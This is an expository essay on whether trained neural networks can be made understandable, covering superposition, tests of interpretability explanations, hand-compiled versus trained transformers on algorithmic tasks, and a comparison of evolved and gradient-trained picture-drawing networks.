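# Can training produce neural networks that people can understand?

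## What it means to understand a trained network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Programmers write the code that lays out the layers, but training sets the weights, which start out random. A procedure called gradient descent runs the network on examples, measures its error as a single number called the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats these steps many times.

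A trained network may work very well, but it comes with no explanation of how it works. Its makers can print every weight and repeat every multiplication and still be unable to tell why it chose one Go move over another. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain this, resembles trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program. How much researchers can recover depends on their tools and on whether training leaves anything readable in the network.

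Most of the networks in dispute are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token gets a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the earlier layers' results. Attention layers, which copy information from one token's stream to another's, alternate with MLP layers, which process each token separately. The MLP layers contain the neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. A final step converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

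### Senses of "understanding"

People disagree about whether they can understand trained networks partly because they mean different things by "understand". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separated several ideas that papers had conflated. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and step has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by this scheme.

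Lipton also argued that no type of model is automatically easy to understand. A deep decision tree, or a linear model with very many inputs, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Parts that look readable can also be misleading. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk in a linear model may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency.

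A person cannot simulate anything the size of a language model by hand. *One way to think about ML transparency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that simulation would be the wrong standard anyway. Someone who could simulate a strong game-playing program in their head could play as well as the program, so nothing better than a human would count as understandable. The post proposes "theory simulatability" instead. An algorithm passes this test if a person can study it for a few hours, hand back the materials, and then run it with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Monte Carlo tree search, a method that picks moves by exploring possible continuations of a game, passes. A big neural network fails because nobody can memorise the weights, and without them the person doesn't know what to do next.

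Commenters on the post pointed out that a large decision tree also fails this test, although people usually call decision trees interpretable. They also noted that someone with the training data could pass by training a new network on paper. The post's author replied that this person would understand the training but not the model. One commenter thought the underlying idea was compressibility, meaning whether the algorithm has a description short enough to carry away.

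In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) centre their argument on this notion. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines in a course, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the brain's learning rules are likewise far easier to understand than what the learning produces. They contrast tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but can be played without losing by following three rules, with Go. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly, and any short list would leave out rules that matter a good deal.

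Their reason is that most of what a capable network contains comes from the world, which is full of particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. Facts like these don't follow from any principle, so a network can only have them by storing them. Lillicrap and Kording also note that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be shrunk below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks were not readable.

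This is a good argument against a short description of the whole network, but a weaker one against understanding its parts. An encyclopedia can't be compressed into a page either, but people can still look up "balloon" in it. Understanding a network in this way depends on whether it has anything like entries, and whether they share a general method of looking things up. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are betting that it does. The talk *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) states the field's core hypothesis that models learn algorithms humans could comprehend, because those algorithms lower the loss, but that training doesn't reward making them legible. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this possibility. They suggest that a good enough intermediate language would let people write a strong network directly, without training, which would be a demanding test of whether anyone had understood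 one.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical definition. People understand how a network makes decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. The natural order of work is then to break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. This definition is the most useful of these for comparing cases, mainly because an attempt to meet it can fail.

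### Three properties and four questions

Under any definition of understanding, "this network is understandable" can mean different things. A network has transparency in principle if it has a structure that a person could describe and use, whether or not anyone has. It has achieved transparency once people have described that structure and the description has passed a test it could have failed. A solution is learnable if gradient descent reliably finds it, which requires more than the network being able to represent it. A solution with a usable structure might exist that training never finds, or that training finds but nobody recognises.

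So anyone who offers a network as understandable has four questions to answer:

1. Does an understandable network for the task exist?
2. Does training reach it?
3. What does it cost in performance or compute?
4. Has anyone understood it, by a test that could have failed?

An example from the LessWrong post shows why it helps to keep these questions separate. Mike Wu and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that grew with the size of the decision tree needed to imitate the network. This produced networks that performed competitively and that smaller trees could imitate, though training took nearly twice as long. But the trees agreed with the networks on only about 85–90% of test examples, and a commenter asked what happens if something goes wrong in one of the other cases. Someone who has read the tree understands the tree rather than the network itself, so the method has not made much progress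 on the fourth question.

### Why one neuron can respond to several things

The obvious way to break a network into parts is to look at one neuron at a time and find what activates it. This sometimes works, but often a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cats and cars.

The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, and researchers usually picture each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. A network can store more than two features there if their directions overlap, but the overlap causes errors.

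Five features, A to E, can be stored in two dimensions as arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart like the points of a pentagon. To read a feature, the network measures how far the current activity extends along that feature's arrow. If only A is present, at strength 1, then A reads 1. Its neighbours, B and E, each read about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, although neither is present. C and D lie 144 degrees away and read about −0.81. When two features are present, each reading is the sum of the readings they would produce separately.

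| Present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only A is present, a threshold can remove the false readings. The ReLU already sets the negative ones to zero. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU also removes the two false positives and leaves A at 0.69, which the network can scale back up to 1. However, this removes a faint A too, such as one with a strength of 0.3.

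When A and B are both present, the threshold still picks out the right features, but the readings overstate their strength. When A and C are both present, the threshold misses both and picks out B, which is absent, because only B's reading is above 0.31. No other rule could distinguish this case from B alone at strength 0.62, because both produce exactly the same point in the plane.

Whether the packing is worth it therefore depends on how often features occur together. If the five features occur independently, two or more coincide on 81% of inputs when each is present on half of them, but on only 8% when each is present on a tenth.

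*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions when each feature is usually absent. The networks compressed a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a weight matrix W, then tried to recover it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b supplies the threshold. The loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. One network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. A feature present on its own then gave its partner a negative reading, which the ReLU set to zero. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five,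 arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

The same experiments show the learnability problem on a small scale. Elhage and colleagues found that with only two dimensions, gradient descent had trouble reaching the best arrangement, the pentagon. A single training run did not reliably find it, so to get clean results they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

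It is harder to know how much of this applies to large models, because the toy data had known, independent features. The paper calls it "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks. Large models do have limited space. By layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, about 100 neurons have written to the residual stream for each of its dimensions. But a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. If two neurons store two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to both neurons, then each neuron responds to both features even though there is enough room for each feature to have its own neuron. A rotation would separate them.

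Superposition also does not make a network unintelligible in principle. The pentagon has superposition, and the table above describes it completely. But superposition does rule out reading such a network one neuron at a time, and it may make the connections hard to read too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study weights that arise from this kind of overlap and regard them as a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model in general.

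### How researchers test an explanation

The oldest test is human rating, in which people look at the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron and judge whether they have something in common. This is slow, and people can see patterns that aren't there.

In a stricter test, a person or an AI model sees only a written description of a neuron, predicts where the neuron will be active, and is scored on how well the predictions match its actual activity. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) applied this test to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model, using the larger GPT-4 to write and score the descriptions. Just over 1,000 neurons got a description that scored 0.8 or more. Even high-scoring descriptions can be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the best-scoring 0.6% and found a precision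 of 0.64, so in roughly a third of the cases where a description predicted activity, the neuron was inactive. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), for example, one feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" still scored highly.

Ablation means switching off part of a network, by setting its activity to zero or to its average, and seeing what changes. The result needs to be compared with the effect of switching off parts picked at random. In one example from *Sparse Transformer* (2026), removing 11 random neurons left the probability of the predicted word at 99.8% of its former value. Removing 20 neurons that the researchers had identified as a circuit, a set of parts that together carry out one computation, typically cut the probability to about 12%.

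Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network really computes. For circuits, researchers usually estimate it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a typical formula:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

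A perfect circuit scores 1. But the score only checks outputs, and a circuit can reproduce an output without being everything in the network that produces it. For some prompts in *Sparse Transformer*, a small circuit was enough to reproduce the prediction, yet removing it left much of the word's probability in place, which suggests a second route through the network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, notes that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc, and splits it into two measures, one for how well the circuit performs and one for how closely it tracks the full model. The scores can also rank circuits in the wrong order. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same method and found pairs in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on fresh examples. In one setting, trusting the score on such pairs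 lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

The last test measures how much an explanation leaves out, in terms of training compute. Researchers replace part of a model with the explanation meant to account for it, measure the new loss, and estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to that loss. Gao and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features. When they substituted the rewritten activity at one layer, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which tests how much better the substitute does than removing the layer's activity altogether.

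## Transformers written by hand compared with transformers trained on the same task

Readable transformers exist, because people have written some by hand. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language for writing them, whose operations match the parts of a transformer.

A RASP program works on whole sequences at once, starting with the input tokens and their positions. Some operations change each entry separately, as an MLP layer does. Two others, "select" and "aggregate", move information between positions. "Select" compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as having the same token. "Aggregate" then gives each position the average of some value over the positions marked for it. Together they correspond to one attention head, which also takes weighted averages over positions. RASP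 has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

This program counts how often each token occurs in the input:

```
same_token = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same_token)
```

For the word "hello", with each letter as a token, it returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. The second line counts the marked positions, which is hard for an attention head because it computes averages, not totals. Weiss and colleagues get around this by adding a marker to the start of the input. Each position attends equally to the marker and to every copy of its own letter, and the head averages a value that is 1 at the marker and 0 at the letters. If a letter occurs w times, the average is x = 1/(1 + w), and an MLP layer can recover the count as w = 1/x − 1.

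| Letter | Attends to | x | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | marker, h | 1/2 | 1 |
| e | marker, e | 1/2 | 1 |
| first l | marker, both l's | 1/3 | 2 |
| second l | marker, both l's | 1/3 | 2 |
| o | marker, o | 1/2 | 1 |

### From code to weights

RASP only works out how many layers and heads a program needs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that produces the actual weights. In the counting program, each letter gets its own dimension of the residual stream. The attention head's weights give a score of 1 to the start marker and any position with the same letter, and 0 to everything else. The compiler multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, the step that turns scores into attention weights adding up to 1. As a result, the positions that scored 1 share almost all the attention equally. The head writes x into the stream, and the MLP layer works as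 a lookup table. Its first half finds the range that x falls in, and its second half outputs the matching count. The compiler can list every possible value of x in advance because it is given the vocabulary and the maximum input length.

Longer programs compile the same way. Tracr draws a graph of the program's operations, works out which values each one can take, builds an attention or MLP block for each, and assigns the blocks to layers. Each variable gets its own dimensions, at right angles to all the others, so there is no superposition and a person can label each dimension. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues described, including sorting and checking brackets.

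Tracr wastes space. It reserves a variable's dimensions in every layer, even if only one layer uses them, and it sometimes uses more layers than the program needs. But a network that people understood before running it can do these tasks.

### What training finds for the same tasks

Weiss and colleagues also checked whether training produces the programs they had written. For each of eight tasks, they trained four transformers with the number of layers and heads its program required. The best of the four got more than 99.5% of the test outputs right on seven tasks, and about 96% on the eighth, listing tokens by frequency. So the programs were a good guide to the size of network needed.

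The programs were a poorer guide to what the trained networks did. Only the counting program above clearly reappeared in a trained network's attention pattern. In the network that learned to reverse a string, one head matched the program, but the head that should have measured the string's length attended mostly to the last position instead of evenly to all of them. The sorting program needs two layers, one to count how many tokens are smaller than each token and one to move each token to its place. Transformers with one layer still averaged 99.0% accuracy. Their attention was fairly uniform, which suggested to Weiss and colleagues that they were exploiting the small alphabet of 100 symbols. A single head can count how often each symbol occurs, and the network can then compute the output at each position from those counts.

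Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on three tasks, including sorting, with a penalty for attention patterns that differed from those of the hand-written program. The networks learned similar patterns on all three tasks, with at least 99% accuracy. The architecture could implement the hand-written solutions, but ordinary training did not favour them.

Gradient descent can even move a network away from a program it started with. Lindner and colleagues froze the weights of compiled models and trained a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for changing any layer's output. For a program that computes the fraction of earlier tokens equal to "x", the residual stream shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. In an 8-dimensional version, the important variables kept mostly separate dimensions, the unused letters disappeared, and the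 position markers overlapped, much as in the toy models of superposition.

The sorting model also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original compiled model's. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was around 0.8. The compiled model stored each token's destination by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed model seemed to store it as the size of a single number. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this change.

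### Shortcuts

The differences between handwritten and trained transformers matter more when the input changes. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies automata, simple machines that have a limited number of states and move between them as they read each symbol. A parity automaton has two states, which record whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s. The obvious algorithm switches state at each 1. A recurrent network can run this algorithm directly because it reads one symbol at a time, but a transformer would need a layer for every symbol to run it.

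Liu and colleagues proved that a shallower solution always exists. A transformer can first work out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring symbols, then of pairs of pairs, and so on, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For a large class of automata, a fixed number of layers is enough however long the input is. Parity needs one layer, in which an attention head adds up the 1s and the MLP looks up whether the total is odd or even.

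They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs scored above 99% on new sequences of the same kind. Networks with at most 16 layers can't have been processing 100 symbols at one step per layer, so the trained networks must have been using shortcuts. Individual runs were unstable, and some got worse with more training.

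For parity, the errors suggest that the network's shortcut was to count the 1s and look up the answer for that total. Each symbol in the training sequences had a 50% chance of being a 1. Accuracy dropped when the proportion of 1s changed, and it was worse for totals that had been rare in training, as one would expect if the lookup table had no reliable entries for unfamiliar totals. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences, while a recurrent network stayed perfect.

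This is indirect evidence about the mechanism. Liu and colleagues also looked inside some networks and found attention heads that computed simple sums and others that matched one of their theoretical constructions, but they could interpret only a few simple models. To fix the errors, they trained transformers to write down each intermediate state and biased attention towards recent tokens. These networks learned the step-by-step solution and worked on longer sequences.

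### Predicting which algorithms training will learn

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tried to predict when a transformer would learn a solution that still works on inputs longer than any in training. They defined a restricted version of RASP, called RASP-L, that leaves out operations they thought would be hard to learn. Numbers must be small integers, and a program can compare positions or move to the next one, but cannot do other arithmetic on them. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

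1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. A simple RASP-L program describes the solution.
3. The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails elsewhere.

Their experiments agreed with the conjecture on all seven tasks:

| Task | Simple RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained up to length 50, near perfect at 100 |
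| Find the most frequent token | Yes | Trained up to length 10, median accuracy 50% at 60 |
| Copy a string with no repeated tokens | Yes | Trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | Yes | Trained up to length 35 or more, strong at 50 |
| Copy a string of two repeating tokens | No | Failed |
| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | No | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

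The table alone is not strong evidence, because someone who already knew which tasks were hard could have designed the language to fit. Changing the tasks gave better evidence. For parity, Zhou and colleagues had the network write the running answer after each 1, with labels to help it find its place, which makes a short program possible. All models trained on lengths up to 40 were perfect at length 50. For addition, they added similar labels and reversed the digits of the answer, so that the network could work out each carry from the digit it had just written. Most runs became perfect on 50-digit sums once training included sums of more than 40 digits. Writing out intermediate steps for the most-frequent-token task made the program more complicated, and the network did worse, as the conjecture predicted.

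Zhou and colleagues said that the conjecture predicts behaviour, and did not claim that the trained weights resemble a compiled program. They also acknowledged that finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, so a "hard" task may have a short program that they missed.

### The same task with several programs

Parity is a useful test because more than one program solves it. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) built a compiler that allows loops by running the same layer repeatedly, and used it to write three parity programs. One adds up the 1s and looks up whether the total is odd or even, in a single layer. The other two pass a parity bit along the sequence, one position per layer. One of these finds a token's left neighbour by its absolute position in the input, and the other by its relative position. All three compiled models always gave the right answer.

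Shaw and colleagues then asked how much of each program a limited training set could teach. They took inputs of up to 20 symbols and deleted every rule, and every condition within a rule, that made no difference on those inputs. They tested what was left on inputs of 21 to 40 symbols:

| Program | Behaviour of the reduced version on longer inputs |
|---|---|
| Step by step, absolute positions | Fails, because nothing specifies the new positions |
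| Step by step, relative positions | Works at every length |
| Add and look up | Works only if the total number of 1s occurred in training |

They also trained networks on each program's intermediate values. The MLP learned what to output at every step, while the other weights kept their compiled values. These networks behaved just like the reduced programs. Trained this way, a network needed only short examples to learn a parity algorithm that works at any length.

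With ordinary training, which uses only inputs and final answers, every kind of transformer that Shaw and colleagues tried behaved like the add-and-look-up program, even though a network with enough layers could have learned the step-by-step one. The reduced step-by-step program has 7 rules, and the reduced add-and-look-up program has 31, so training did not favour the program with fewer rules. Shaw and colleagues noted that the add-and-look-up program was the one that needed the fewest layers.

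The result was similar on a harder task, SCAN, in which a model must translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Shaw and colleagues wrote a program that parses each command and compiled it into a transformer, which solved every example. It used fewer than 2,000 hidden MLP units but up to 512 layers. Transformers trained in the ordinary way did poorly on the difficult test sets, and adding layers didn't help, even with as many as 256 to read the command and 256 to write the actions.

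### Theory since 2025

Theorists have since tried to work out when training should succeed. Several results use C-RASP, a version of RASP in which counting is the only way to combine information from different positions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that if a C-RASP program can solve a task with written intermediate steps, then a transformer can learn to solve it at all lengths from examples of bounded length. This fits what happened with parity. However, the proof requires long enough training examples and an idealised learner that prefers small, simple transformers, and gradient descent may not have that preference.

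*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that, for C-RASP programs, the training length needed to generalize to longer inputs grows faster than any computable function, so it cannot be computed in general. A restricted part of the language has a computable bound, but that bound is exponential. Success on inputs twice as long as those in training is therefore good evidence of a general algorithm, but no finite test of this kind can confirm one for every program.

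In the broadest comparison of theory with experiment, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) checked the predictions of seven theories against both small transformers and pretrained language models. No theory explained all the results. Predictions that a task would be hard held up much better than predictions that it would be easy. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to the fact that theorists usually show a task is easy by constructing a transformer by hand, which does not guarantee that training can find it. Only one of the seven theories addresses learnability.

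Some predictions were correct for the wrong reason. Several theories say that transformers lack the power to compute parity, but in these experiments the networks could not even fit their training data, which suggests a problem with optimisation. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity on lengths seen in training, perhaps because they supplied the correct state at every position and kept the best of 20 runs. Other predictions were too pessimistic. Small transformers learned to follow a chain of lookups through a text, a task that C-RASP handles badly, and they generalised to longer inputs.

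### Attempts to close the gap

One response is to restrict training to networks that can be converted into code. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) by limiting the weights to settings that correspond to a valid RASP-like program, with attention that makes definite selections and variables that take one of a fixed set of values. The code they extracted after training is faithful by construction because it performs the same computation as the network, but it may still be long or hard to follow. The method also doesn't show what an unrestricted transformer would have learned.

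Gupta and colleagues wanted realistic networks with known circuits to test interpretability methods on. In *InterpBench* (2024), they started from programs compiled with Tracr and trained new networks to carry out the same computation. The basic technique swaps part of a network's activity for its activity on another input, makes the equivalent swap in the program, and trains the network until both swaps have the same effect on the output. This did not reliably produce the intended circuit. A stricter version did so by also training the rest of the network to have no influence on the output.

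The result was a set of 86 transformers with known circuits. An automatic circuit-finding method called ACDC identified these circuits substantially better than an older method, subnetwork probing. But the networks are very small and each contains a single algorithm, while a language model has to do many things at once. Gupta and colleagues therefore present the benchmark as a minimum requirement. A method that can't find the circuits in these small networks is unlikely to give faithful results on a large model.

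Both projects change the training. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, instead took small transformers trained in the ordinary way and tried to recover programs from them. They first rewrote each network as a program in terms of tokens and positions. This translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale the activity at each layer, can be replaced by fixed linear ones. The program for a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent character had 16,201,616 lines. They then used ablation to find the lines that mattered, and replaced complicated operations with standard ones where possible, which reduced the program to three lines. The program for a one-layer network trained on the same task went from 56 lines to three. Both short programs count each character and output the one with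 the highest count.

A program passed if it gave the same answers as the network, at every relevant position, on at least 90% of random inputs. The networks had trained on inputs shorter than 50 tokens, and the test inputs had up to 150. At least one network generalised to longer inputs on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and Huang and colleagues recovered a program for all eight. They recovered none for the other three. They also tried 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Networks generalised on 14 of these, and the method recovered programs for nine of the 14 and none of the other three.

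Some of the recovered programs matched what people had guessed. To copy a string without repeats, the network labels each position with the token before it, then finds the position whose label matches the current token and outputs the token there. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head. Unlike the program that Tracr compiles, the sorting network found the smallest number larger than the one it had just written, a natural method for a model that produces its answer one token at a time.

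This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can produce readable programs and that people can then read them. But Huang and colleagues concentrated on the networks that generalised best, and a program can pass the test while disagreeing with the network on a tenth of inputs. They take their method's failures on the other networks as a sign that those networks contain no short program, but the method also failed on five languages where the network did generalise. A network can also be understandable without generalising. For example, "count the 1s and look up the answer" clearly describes a parity network that fails on unfamiliar totals, and someone who knew this could predict where the network fails.

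### From small tasks to language

Weiss and colleagues say that nobody expects to write a language model in RASP, and Lindner and colleagues expect that no one will ever compile one. RASP programs give one definite output, whereas many of a language model's circuits work by making some next tokens slightly more or less probable. Researchers also chose these tasks because they have short solutions, but most of what a language model needs is particular facts of the kind Lillicrap and Kording had in mind.

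The small tasks are more useful as warnings, because some networks got nearly every answer right using a method their designers did not intend. Developers of a language model have many more opportunities to misjudge how it works.

Small transformers may also show what some parts of a language model look like. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model reduces to a simple program, but suggest that it might contain short programs for particular jobs. Induction heads are an encouraging example, since researchers have found them both in real language models and in small networks that copy strings. Researchers don't yet know how many more such programs there are, and they can't find out by studying small transformers alone. When Altabaa and colleagues gave pretrained language models the same kinds of tasks, the models behaved differently from small transformers trained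 from scratch, so what a network learns depends on its data and training as well as its architecture.

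## Two networks that draw the same picture

A network can be readable even if nobody wrote it by hand. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares three small networks that evolved on a website where people bred pictures with new networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The trained networks copied the pictures almost perfectly but produced them in a very different way. People could make sense of much of what happened inside the evolved networks and almost nothing inside the trained ones.

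### How the networks draw

Each network draws a single picture, one pixel at a time. It takes the pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre, along with a constant, and outputs a colour.

The neurons use several functions, including sine waves and bell curves, which make some patterns easy to draw. For example, a bell curve centred on zero has the same value at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If later neurons receive x only through this bell curve, everything they draw has matching left and right halves.

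The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a site that ran from 2008 until around 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The site made new pictures by randomly changing the weights of the parents' networks and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it, but nobody set a target. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a surviving archive of 9,758 published pictures and their ancestors.

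Kumar and colleagues concentrated on a picture of a skull. To make the comparison fair, they rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that does exactly the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layers and functions, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel. The evolved network's weights would therefore also have worked in the trained network.

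### Comparing the insides

The input is just a position, so researchers can draw a neuron's activity as a picture too, colouring each pixel by how active the neuron is there. The picture shows the neuron's response to every input the network can receive, and nobody could make such a picture for a language model.

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network has only 24 distinct patterns, and the other neurons mostly pass these along. In the trained network, the left and right halves don't match until the output. Earlier layers contain many irregular, finely detailed patterns that somehow combine to form a skull.

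In the second comparison, a weight sweep, Kumar and colleagues varied one weight, held the others fixed, and redrew the picture at each value.

| Picture | Evolved network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight changes the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink | Changing a weight distorts the skull and usually breaks its symmetry |
| Butterfly | The wings change together | The wings often stop matching |
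| Apple | One weight swings the stem from side to side | A weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem |

Kumar and colleagues picked sweeps that showed each network at its best while trying to keep them representative, and they published the full set.

They call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because several separate parts of the network represent a single concept, and entangled because those parts also affect things that should be independent. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", in which each concept is represented once and can change without affecting the others.

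A simpler drawing shows the difference. Suppose that bump(z) is a narrow peak at z = 0, and a network has to draw two eyes, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Either of these formulas will do:

```
unified:    bump(|x| − 0.5)
fractured:  bump(x − 0.5) + bump(x + 0.5)
```

The unified and fractured formulas draw practically the same eyes. Changing 0.5 to 0.4 in the unified formula moves both eyes inwards, but the fractured formula has a separate number for each eye, so changing one number moves only one eye. If that change also bent the jaw, the fractured formula would be entangled as well.

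The fractured formula is still easy to read, so fracture alone doesn't make a network unintelligible. The trained skull is much harder to read because it has so many irregular pieces. Kumar and colleagues, though, were mainly worried that fractured networks might be worse at generalising, learning new things and being creative.

### What the comparison establishes

The picture shows everything the network does, at least at the resolution of the training grid. Someone who tested both skull networks on every pixel would find almost no difference between their outputs. This one pair is enough to show that even complete knowledge of a network's outputs does not reveal its internal structure.

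The result extends beyond skulls. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes how different weights can produce the same function with very different activity inside, and how spare neurons add more ways to do this. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the problem in causal terms, as two representations that can match in everything an observer sees but differ when someone intervenes. A weight sweep is one such intervention. In the reverse problem, several explanations can fit one network.

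The experiment also shows that ordinary training can fail to find an understandable network even when one exists, as it did for the skull. Readability did not reduce accuracy here, but only because the evolved network drew the original picture. Choosing pictures from Picbreeder guaranteed that a suitable network existed, which would not be guaranteed for an arbitrary photograph.

The evidence that people understood the evolved network is good but incomplete. Kumar and colleagues could see what a weight controlled after sweeping it through a range of values. In a stricter test, someone would look at the neurons and predict the result of a sweep.

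### Is gradient descent the cause?

Kumar and colleagues checked two simpler explanations for the disorganisation. One was the unusual mixture of activation functions, but standard networks they trained with only ReLUs were disorganised too.

The other was that the trained network might be orderly when viewed along different directions. A rotation might separate what the neurons mix, as with the two features stored at 45 degrees to a pair of neurons. Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its main directions of variation, but this made the skull network look only slightly tidier. They also varied groups of weights in random directions. The evolved network's picture still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's picture still lost its structure.

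Rotation can't be the whole explanation. If every direction in a layer were symmetric, every neuron would be too, because a mix of symmetric patterns is itself symmetric. But there could still be a few clean directions among the messy ones, and a random sweep would probably miss them.

It is harder to say which part of the evolved network's history caused the difference. Its ancestors became symmetric between steps 20 and 36, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later versions inherited the symmetry. The networks also started small and grew, and people chose the pictures, perhaps partly because they like symmetry.

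The sweeps may also favour the evolved networks. Picbreeder made new pictures by changing weights at random, so a network would have had few attractive descendants if every change ruined its picture. The evolved networks had therefore been selected, over many rounds, for withstanding changes much like those in a weight sweep. Gradient descent applies no such pressure. This would help explain the difference in the sweep results, and Kumar and colleagues argue that open-ended search favours networks that adapt easily.

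An older experiment suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm but with particular Picbreeder images as its targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore blame what they call "conventional" training, with one fixed objective and a fixed architecture, and leave open whether gradient descent could do better if it were used differently.

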